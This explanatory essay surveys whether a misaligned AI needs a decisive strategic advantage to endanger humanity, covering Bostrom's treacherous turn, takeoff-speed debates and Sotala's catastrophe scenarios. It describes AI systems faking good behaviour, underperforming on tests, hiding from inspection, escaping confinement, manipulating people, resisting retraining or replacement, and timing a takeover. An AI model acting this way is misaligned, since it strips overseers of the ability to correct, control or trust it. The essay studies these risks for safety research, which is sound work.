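# Whether a misaligned AI needs a decisive strategic advantage before it can threaten humanity

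## The question and its terms

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about artificial intelligence. In many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, a system with the wrong goals gains this advantage and then uses it against people. Researchers disagree about whether an AI would need such an advantage to cause a catastrophe or could do so with much less.

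If an AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage before it can threaten humanity, then preventing the advantage prevents the threat. For a time, safety can rest on what AI systems cannot do, whatever their goals, and a developer would only need to show that a system is too weak to gain that advantage. If an AI can threaten humanity with less, showing this provides much less assurance of safety, and people start to depend earlier on the system's goals or on their own ability to contain it.

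### Basic terms

A **misaligned AI** is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, which during training looked exactly the same as having learned to collect the coin.

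People also use "misaligned" more loosely. The same report calls a chatbot misaligned because it threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended. A narrower sense matters more for questions about takeover. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines a system as misaligned in this sense if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A chatbot that produces a nasty sentence without steering towards any particular outcome is misaligned only in the loose sense.

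A **human-level system** is about as capable as a skilled person across most intellectual work. It could do the job of a competent programmer, accountant or paralegal. The term slightly understates what such a system can do, because a company can copy it and run it fast. Ten thousand copies working through the night are more like a large firm than a single colleague.

A **superintelligence** is far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, adds that the task must leave room for superiority, which excludes tic-tac-toe. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system that outdid the best biologists at biology, the best generals at strategy and the best negotiators at negotiation would be approaching superintelligence.

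**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years, though the boundaries vary a bit. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts hours to weeks as fast and months to years as slow. Kokotajlo (2019) illustrates a slower takeoff with a slogan from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took eighty years, that means between about ten months and eight years. Speed affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a fast takeoff could leave the first project far ahead of everyone else. In a slow takeoff, as Pimpale notes, several projects may be advancing at once, with none far ahead of the others.

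**Takeover** means AI systems deliberately seizing control of the world from humans, by force or otherwise. If AI systems already ran most of the world's armies and police forces, they could take over fairly easily by refusing human orders and issuing their own, because people would already have handed over most of the power. At the other extreme, an AI with no job and no resources escapes from a secure laboratory and takes everything by its own efforts. Carlsmith treats these cases as two ends of a spectrum, based on how much power the AIs were given and how much they seized. The spectrum excludes transfers of power that people make willingly and that no AI later abuses.

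**Loss of control** is a wider term. It covers AI systems operating outside human direction to any degree, from an incident that engineers contain within an hour to a permanent condition. Several authors use it more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Carlsmith reserves it for the most extreme case, in which AIs that no longer follow their instructions are the dominant actors on the planet, and prefers it to "takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort.

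**Disempowerment** means that humans permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they die. Disempowered people might live long, comfortable lives while AI systems set every budget and decide every court case, with no one able to overrule or replace those systems. The loss must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people delegate decisions all the time, and that this is not disempowerment as long as they keep a realistic way to take the decisions back.

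Other writers use "disempowerment" to mean several different things. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2025) distinguishes three. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who decides who plays and how they train does not dominate the team, because the coach acts with its consent and for its good. In *incapacitation*, people lose the means to build a decent life, such as access to food, shelter and each other's company. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Disenfranchisement is closest to disempowerment as defined above, though Bales does not require it to be permanent.

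Bales concludes that AI power could disempower humans in various ways, but that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI power, and that the case for expecting so much power is speculative. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the same analysis to object that many things called disempowerment fall well short of an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. So showing that AI will "disempower" people does not establish how bad the outcome would be.

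### Three questions in one

"Must a misaligned AI first gain a decisive strategic advantage?" sounds like a single question. It runs together three:

1. What ability would an AI need to kill everyone, or to disempower everyone permanently?
2. What ability would it need to cause mass death short of that?
3. At what point would it choose to act?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction strictly, as no living human remaining, so a catastrophe that kills billions does not count if some people survive. Humans live all over the planet, and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others. Anyone who argues that a misaligned AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain both the catastrophe and what happens to the survivors.

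Some simple bookkeeping from the same paper keeps the two apart. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a central part. Let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three, given that C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

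To take invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of coming through it with a future intact is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. Showing that AI could cause a catastrophe tells us something about P(C) but nothing yet about Q. The final term covers futures in which people permanently lose their say without a catastrophe. It can be dropped only by assuming that this cannot happen.

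Mass death, by contrast, does not obviously require extraordinary ability. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. Sotala calls the capability to do harm on this scale a *major strategic advantage* and sets the threshold at ten million deaths.

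The nuclear example also shows that "ability" has to include an AI's position as well as its intelligence. A system can be brilliant at mathematics but have almost no influence outside its chat window, and a mediocre system that controls a power grid may be more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that affect how much influence an AI has: how critical the systems it works with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators permit it to do.

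The remaining question is when a misaligned AI would act. It might never use an ability to kill millions, or it might try to take over with no real hope of winning and kill millions in the failed attempt. Bostrom argues that it would behave well until it could win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares shutting down and updating a misbehaving model to recalling a faulty car. Unlike a car, a smart enough AI could work out that faking good behaviour, in training and afterwards, would let it gain power later.

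Whether waiting is the better plan depends on the alternatives. In the next essay of the same series, Carlsmith compares the AI with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. The employee thinks she has a fifty-fifty chance of success. If she succeeds, she gets ten million dollars but has to live on the run under another name, and if she fails, she may face the police. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her current job. An AI that plans ahead would have to weigh the same kinds of factors.

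Carlsmith sets this out in words. As a formula, let p be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. Let V be the value it places on succeeding, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value it places on failing, and S the value of its best option that involves no grab for power. ("Value" is shorthand for how the system's planning ranks outcomes, and implies no feelings.) Acting beats waiting or behaving when

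p × V + (1 − p) × F > S,

which, so long as the AI prefers success to failure, is the same as

p > (S − F) / (V − F).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success is worth 100 to the AI (V), failure is worth −50 (F), and carrying on quietly is worth 10 (S). The AI should act once its chance of success passes 40%. If it then learns that its developers will retrain it next week and replace its goals, S might fall to −20. The threshold would fall to 20%, although the AI has not become any more capable. If success is practically certain, F stops mattering and the AI only has to prefer success to its best peaceful option. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature assumed this last case, which is why it didn't need to discuss the others much.

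So a decisive strategic advantage might be necessary for the worst outcome and still be a poor guide to when trouble starts.

### What counts as having the advantage

Even for the threat of killing or disempowering everyone, whether a misaligned AI needs a decisive strategic advantage depends on how that advantage is defined, and the two most useful definitions give different answers.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage in terms of domination, as a lead large enough to achieve complete control of the world. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's surroundings. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be insufficient today. A ruler also has to survive the victory and keep control. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, perhaps requiring a position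 that no existing or future attack could overturn.

Carlsmith ties the term instead to what would happen if the AI tried. Roughly, an AI has the advantage if an attempt to kill or disempower all humans would succeed. (The essay mostly discusses a stronger version, in which the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes, and acknowledges that this asks for somewhat more than Bostrom did. Carlsmith also allows several AIs to hold the advantage between them.)

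Under the "succeeds if it tries" definition, the claim that a takeover requires a decisive strategic advantage is close to a truism. An AI that deliberately tried to take over and succeeded must have been able to, unless it was just lucky. An AI with a one-in-fifty chance might try and succeed, but it would be odd to say that it had a decisive strategic advantage, just as it would be odd to credit a lottery winner with the ability to pick the right numbers.

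Under the domination definition, the claim is substantive, and false for some catastrophes. Suppose an AI sets out to destroy humanity and succeeds with an engineered disease. Some weeks later the power stations stop because nobody is left to run them, and the AI stops too. The AI had a decisive strategic advantage by Carlsmith's definition, because it succeeded at what it tried, but not by Bostrom's, because it never dominated the world and never could have. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of this event and still disagree about whether the AI needed a decisive strategic advantage.

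Changing the definition doesn't help answer the other two questions. An AI that killed a hundred million people before its operators shut it down would have lacked a decisive strategic advantage under either definition. Both definitions also describe what an AI could do and leave open whether it would. Bostrom and Kokotajlo both distinguish having the ability from using it.

Some later definitions close the gap, or were built for different purposes. Pimpale counts something as a decisive strategic advantage only if its holder might plausibly use it. By that definition, a disease that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few could qualify for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Patell and Guest (2026), writing about rivalry between states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require the holder to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale's definition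 makes sense for judging governments, whose scruples are at least partly known. For a misaligned AI, it would combine what the system can do with when it would act, and developers may be unable to observe the system's willingness to act.

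## 2014: Bostrom's argument that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win

Bostrom's account of when a misaligned AI would act drew on three older ideas. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. From around 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about how quickly an AI might become more intelligent by repeatedly improving its own program. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody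 could challenge would all qualify. Singletons can therefore be good or bad, but a bad one has no neighbours to invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. Bostrom thought a singleton might form if somebody gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, joined these ideas to a claim about how an AI would behave on the way to a decisive strategic advantage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

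1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so developers may build a very capable AI whose goals differ from theirs.
2. For most such goals, more resources help and human interference hurts.
3. If the AI shows its goals while it is weak, its developers will correct it or shut it down.
4. An AI that understands this will serve its goals better by cooperating for now.
5. Once it is so strong that resistance would fail, it has no more reason to cooperate, and it acts.

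Bostrom calls step 1 the orthogonality thesis and step 2 the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and people take up land and electricity and might switch it off. It could want them out of the way without any malice. Bostrom calls the switch in step 5 the *treacherous turn*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and forms a singleton.

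Steps 1 to 4 don't specify how strong the AI must be before it acts. In terms of the earlier formula, Bostrom's AI waits until p, its chance of success, is close to 1. That makes sense if it loses little by waiting and a lot by failing. But Bostrom also gives a reason to expect less patience. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI may not have such diminishing returns, and so may accept a risky bid for the world (a possibility Sotala later developed).

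*A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), argues instead that a digital system doesn't age, so it could stay hidden for longer than people usually plan ahead. Waiting works best for an AI without rivals and becomes riskier if other AIs are catching up.

An AI can also make this turn without having schemed from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Once it is more capable, it sees that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It does so if nobody can stop it, and otherwise keeps the idea to itself. Its goal never changed, and it wasn't pretending when it behaved well earlier.

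The AI also does not have to care about its own survival. If it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals, it might malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who study the failure place more trust in the next system.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

A developer might keep a new AI in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), watch how it behaves, and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objects that behaving well in the sandbox is the best policy both for a friendly AI and for an unfriendly one that wants to get out.

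As an invented example, suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system has bad goals, and a system with good goals passes the tests 99% of the time. If a system with bad goals can't hide them and passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of bad goals from 20% to about 2.5%. If it hides them well and passes 98% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 19.8%. The pass is then such weak evidence that the developer has to rely almost entirely on what they believed before the tests.

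Tests of ability have the same problem. An AI might deliberately fail the harder ones to avoid causing alarm before it is strong enough to win. Developers could secretly inspect its source code and internal workings, but Bostrom thinks a smart enough AI would realise it was being inspected and adjust its thinking.

This last step is hard for the AI, because keeping its own computations free of incriminating traces, without knowing the inspectors' methods, takes much more foresight than giving nice answers. There might also be a stage in which an AI is smart enough to try to hide its goals but not yet good at it, and its developers catch it. The argument therefore casts much more doubt on behavioural tests than on inspection, and only for systems that can work out what the tests are for. Whether current models behave well for strategic reasons is an empirical question that the argument can't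 settle.

A long record of safe use is not much more reassuring. Bostrom imagines decades in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace each accident to a mistake by the AI. Engineers build smarter systems, which make fewer mistakes, so people conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer AI. Anyone who still warns of disaster has to contend with a history of false alarms and opposition from several large industries. But those accidents came from incompetence, which greater intelligence fixes. Making an AI smarter doesn't correct its goals, and if those goals are wrong, it becomes better at achieving them.

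### The takeover scenario

Bostrom illustrates the argument with a scenario in four phases. In the first, before self-improvement takes over, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence but still relies on human programmers to do most of the work.

In the second phase the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement it makes to itself then makes it better at finding the next, so its abilities increase rapidly. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that it might acquire: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI doesn't need all six at first, since one that excelled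 at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked.

In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI works out a plan, hides its progress and acts docile. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades somebody to connect it to the internet or exploits a security hole. Once online, it can earn or steal money, buy computing power, take over automated laboratories and pay people to do physical work. Bostrom thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

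The last phase begins when the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might kill everyone and destroy any automated systems that could oppose it in a single strike, using a weapon it had already designed and spread around the world (Bostrom's examples include nanotechnology). It might instead hijack political processes or hack into existing weapons, though Bostrom suspects these methods would be needlessly slow. If people could not stop it, it might simply cover the land with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, and people would die from the loss of their habitat without being targeted.

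Bostrom warns against fixating on these details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human can think of. That is reasonable, but it also makes the scenario hard to refute, because the AI would presumably have found any flaw that a reader finds in a plan. The scenario depends mostly on the second phase. The AI is already far more capable than all of humanity by the time the covert preparation starts, so the scenario shows very little about what a human-level system could do.

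The order of the phases is also a bit awkward. Concealment appears in the third phase, but an AI that deliberately fails tests to hide its progress would have to start in the second. Otherwise, its developers would have the whole second phase, which could last anywhere from days to years, to notice what is happening.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might compare to us as a human does to a mouse, or as an elephant does to a mouse.

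### How a lead becomes an advantage

To dominate the world, an AI has to be far ahead of other AI projects as well as of people. Whether the first project gets that far ahead depends on its lead and on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom describes the speed with a rough equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself starts to supply most of the effort. From then on, making the AI smarter also increases the effort that goes into improving it, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to compensate.

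Bostrom's categories of takeoff speed are wider than the usual ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. To estimate typical leads, Bostrom looks at the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union on six strategic technologies. The gap was 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, four for launching satellites, one for launching a person, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

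Suppose one project starts its takeoff six months before the next, and that capability grows a thousandfold during a takeoff, at a steady percentage rate, before levelling off. If takeoff lasts one month, the first project finishes five months before the second starts, and for those five months it is a thousand times as capable as its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts five years, the six-month lead is a tenth of the takeoff, and the first project is never more than about twice as capable, because 1,000 to the power of 1/10 is about 2. In general, if G is the total growth, L the lead and T the length of takeoff, the first project is at most G^(L/T) times as capable as the second when the lead is shorter than the takeoff, and at most G times as capable when it is longer.

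But growth may well not be steady. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and starts downhill.

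The table below applies both patterns to a six-month lead. In the right-hand column, capability grows tenfold over the first three-quarters of the takeoff and a hundredfold over the last quarter.

| Length of takeoff | Largest gap with steady growth | Largest gap if growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| One year | 32 times | 215 times |
| Three years | 3 times | 22 times |
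| Five years | 2 times | 6 times |

All these numbers depend on the invented thousandfold growth, and nobody knows how much more capable than its rivals an AI would have to be to have a decisive strategic advantage. Still, an AI twice as capable as its nearest rival would struggle against all its rivals together, while one a thousand times as capable might defeat them without much difficulty.

A project could also have the advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom notes that the United States never used its nuclear monopoly to rule the world, and lists several things that restrain human groups, such as risk aversion, moral rules, cost and uncertainty about how a seizure of power would turn out. Conspirators also have to worry that they will turn on each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five,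 and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. So all hundred have some reason to keep the existing rules. An AI that is a single unified agent doesn't have this problem, and it may not share the other inhibitions.

### Objections: capabilities spread and leads shrink

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, includes a guest objection from Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its small size. It will usually do better by selling the technology anyway. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest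 of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

A reader replied that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it could steal what others made or become just strong enough to beat the main armies. Christiano answered that theft only works for a group that is better at it than everyone else, and that others were more likely to confiscate a rich AI firm's assets than the firm was to get away with robbing them. But he agreed that a very fast jump in capability, especially an unexpected one, would lead to a decisive strategic advantage. So this part of the dispute is mostly about how likely such a jump is.

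The economist Robin Hanson thought it unlikely. Grace quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture, meaning the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting lots of details right mattered more. If that is how AI improves, no project will leap ahead of the others on the strength of one insight. (Hanson's nine years ended in the early 1990s, well before the methods behind current AI, so they are fairly thin evidence about it.)

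Grace adds that an AI could be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people might control its copies. For example, a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own aims. Grace also notes that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI project. A project that pulls ahead would therefore have to gain most of its lead after the crossover.

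The larger side doesn't always win, however. In the discussion under Grace's notes, one reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease had helped them a great deal and that many local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

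Kokotajlo challenged Christiano's view more directly in a 2019 essay. He accepted Christiano's sped-up Industrial Revolution for the sake of argument, and still put the chance of one project or AI becoming able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He started from how quickly weapons went out of date. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, so a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead is three years to about four months, and technology companies often have leads like that. The leader also wouldn't have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, because it could use all the public ideas and keep its own secret.

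Christiano objected that a project which kept everything to itself would fall behind those that traded, because it would need computers, energy and other people's inventions. Kokotajlo withdrew the original essay's key step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), but because of a different mistake. The essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 36 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals find 12 a year. It is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals find 120 a year and catch up in less than four months. Faster progress cuts the lead the project needs from thirty years to three, but it also cuts the lead the project has from three years to 0.3, so the project is as far short as it was before.

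The leader can still escape this if it produces much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get the advantage. A small organisation might also win by capturing a large one. Kokotajlo imagines AIs taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery". Christiano had agreed that a major nation, unlike a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. So a decisive advantage remains possible in a slow takeoff, but Kokotajlo concedes that it becomes less likely the more widely progress is shared.

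Later forecasts of takeoff speed mostly fall in the range where a lead of some months might or might not be decisive. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start later, at an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Their median from there to superintelligence is about one year, with wide error margins, even if the computing power for training stops growing. Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise finds it plausible that better software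 alone could make progress faster and faster once AI fully automates AI research. With the invented growth rates in the table, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of 32 to 215 in a one-year takeoff, but only 3 to 22 in a three-year one.

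## 2016 to 2019: Sotala's case that an AI could do great harm with less, and act sooner

The size of an AI's lead matters most if the AI must be able to dominate the world before it can do great harm. Kaj Sotala, who studied AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, dropped that assumption in stages. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala still asked how an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and described four routes. Hardware might get so far ahead of software that the first program with general intelligence could run as thousands or millions of copies at once. Machines might design faster machines, or they might design smarter ones. Finally, people might hand over more and more work to AI systems until those systems ran large parts of society.

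In a later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), Sotala departs from Bostrom by arguing that an AI doesn't need a decisive strategic advantage to threaten humanity. It could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world, and it might turn on people before it was sure to win.

"Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes is enough for disaster. Critics often treat the takeover story as a chain, in which the AI has to escape, then gain power, then avoid detection. To use invented numbers, if a takeover requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its overall chance is about 3%. If there are instead five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 23%. Sotala's routes aren't fully independent, though. They all require an AI with a reason to act against people, so a critic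 who rejects that premise can reject every route. The chapter mostly leaves the defense of that premise to other authors.

### Catastrophe without domination

Sotala extended a model from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). The model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that would have to cause it. In this model, catastrophe happens only if a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and then uses it to do major harm. Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of the paper, that humanity losing control of its own future isn't inherently catastrophic.

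Sotala objects that requiring a decisive strategic advantage is too strict, since an AI could destroy civilisation and itself in the same attack. Sotala therefore requires only a major strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for the AI to cause at least ten million deaths.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the stronger condition as a precaution, because people who could handle an AI capable of dominating the world could probably handle a weaker one too. Sotala sees two problems with this. First, if a decisive advantage turned out to be extremely unlikely, people might conclude that they had nothing to worry about. Second, some defences would prevent domination without preventing mass death. For example, if governments could find and switch off every copy of a rogue AI within a month, no AI could rule the world for long, but one could still do enormous damage in that month.

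Sotala concludes that an AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. A major advantage must be at least as likely, because an AI that could dominate the world could also kill ten million people. The size of the difference is a matter of judgment, and the chapter gives no numbers for it.

Some people also meet this threshold already. Sotala thinks the American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity, and that the people in charge haven't used them that way because of their values. If that is right, keeping an AI below superhuman ability offers little protection once somebody has put it in a comparable position.

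### Crucial capabilities

A superintelligence is worrying because it would presumably have whatever abilities a takeover requires. Sotala considers an AI that has only those abilities, which would be just as dangerous. Sotala uses the term *crucial capability* for a single ability, such as cyberattack or persuasion, that could do great damage without general superintelligence. This also answers people who dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence isn't a single quantity, because an AI could be dangerous by being ahead on only the few dimensions that matter.

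Sotala concentrates on biological attack, cyberattack and social manipulation. There is no fixed level of skill at any of these that makes an AI a catastrophic risk, because the level needed depends on the defences at the time. A disease that would devastate a country with poor monitoring might cause a manageable outbreak in one that detects it early and produces vaccines quickly. An AI that hasn't changed could gain a major advantage because a defence lapsed, or lose one because software companies fixed their security holes. A developer who tests only the AI therefore overlooks the defences, which also determine the risk.

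The chapter's precedents include two cyberattacks. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. Another attack, on Ukraine's power grid, cut power to about half the homes in a region of 1.3 million people. But Sotala knew of no cyberattack that had directly killed anyone, so these cases fall far short of ten million deaths.

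The biological precedent is closer in scale, since the Soviet Union produced enough biological weapons to kill huge numbers of people. But its scientists had the laboratories and budget of a superpower, and would have achieved much less without them. An AI with human-level intelligence would have to acquire comparable resources or get help from somebody who had them.

Sotala notes that an AI might need to manipulate only one person, if that person is a head of state. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. An AI that is good at persuasion can recruit people with the skills it lacks, and one that is good at hacking can find material for blackmail.

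Doing damage is easier than benefiting from it. An AI needs electricity and hardware, so wrecking the human economy endangers the AI too as long as that economy supplies them. Sotala therefore expects an AI to be more willing to attack if it can target its opponents without destroying infrastructure, or if it could rebuild what it destroyed. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival, or that miscalculates, could attack with less ability than one that plans to survive.

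### Sotala's four scenarios

Sotala sorts scenarios by five features: the kind of advantage, how capable the AI is when it stops cooperating, where its power comes from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several.

An AI could become free without escaping. Its developers might release it to make money or commit a crime, or because they trust it or think it deserves freedom. Someone who is dying or losing a war might release an AI they know is dangerous, because a small chance of rescue is better than none. Or the AI might stay officially confined to giving advice, but have such a good record that nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

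Sotala gives four examples of how these features can combine:

| Scenario | Advantage | Capability when it turns | Source of power | How it becomes free | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Released for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
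| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined, but effectively in control | One |

*The classic takeover* is Bostrom's four-phase scenario.

In *the gradual takeover*, companies and governments hand over functions to AI systems until they depend on them. People know this is risky, but it is profitable and the systems are very good at their jobs. The "major" label is a bit odd here, because by the end the AIs are making all the decisions. Sotala may have chosen it because no single AI has enough power to dominate the world. The AIs could well have a decisive advantage by Carlsmith's definition, which lets several AIs hold one between them.

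In *Is humanity feeling lucky?*, Google follows an AI strategist's advice and becomes richer, then too powerful for society to stop. Code written by the AI quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant power in the world. The AI never escapes and doesn't have to be superintelligent, so a decisive advantage doesn't strictly require superintelligence. Sabotaging competitors might make a company very rich, but it isn't clear how that company would then prevail over governments with armies.

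*The wars of the desperate AIs* departs furthest from Bostrom. In this scenario, many developers build AI systems, most of them misaligned and none enormously capable. Many of these AIs reason that some other system is probably stronger. They turn on people despite poor odds, because they expect even poorer odds if they wait, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This is the only scenario of the four in which an AI turns on people while it is still weak.

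### Reasons to act early

Sotala borrows a rule for when an AI would attack from Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). The AI attacks if the expected value of attacking, counting both success and failure, is higher than the value of cooperating. This is the same inequality as in Carlsmith's example of the employee. Shulman drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from it. An AI that might lose is less dangerous, both because its attack could fail and because the risk of failure gives it a reason to cooperate. Sotala accepts the rule but lists circumstances that could make a weak AI attack anyway.

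One is a rival AI. Suppose two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage given enough time to prepare. Waiting makes each one stronger, but also makes it more likely that the other will act first. Each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. If each expects the other to reason this way, both have reason to act even earlier.

People can be the rival too. An AI that expects them to destroy it even if it cooperates has little to lose by attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a possible security dilemma, in which both sides have an incentive to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that rapid shifts in power make it hard for AIs and humans to make credible bargains. A side that expects to be much stronger next year can't easily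 assure the other that it will still honour a deal.

An AI may also run out of time because its developers change or replace it. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the EA Forum, considers an AI that hides its goals during training and plans to seize power later. Further training might alter those goals by accident, or the developers might correct them deliberately or replace the model with a better one. An AI that could protect its goals from training would be under less pressure to act soon, but it might become able to attempt a takeover before it could protect them. The post therefore suggests that the first AI with a workable takeover plan could still be worse than humans at many mental tasks and have many of the odd weaknesses of current language models.

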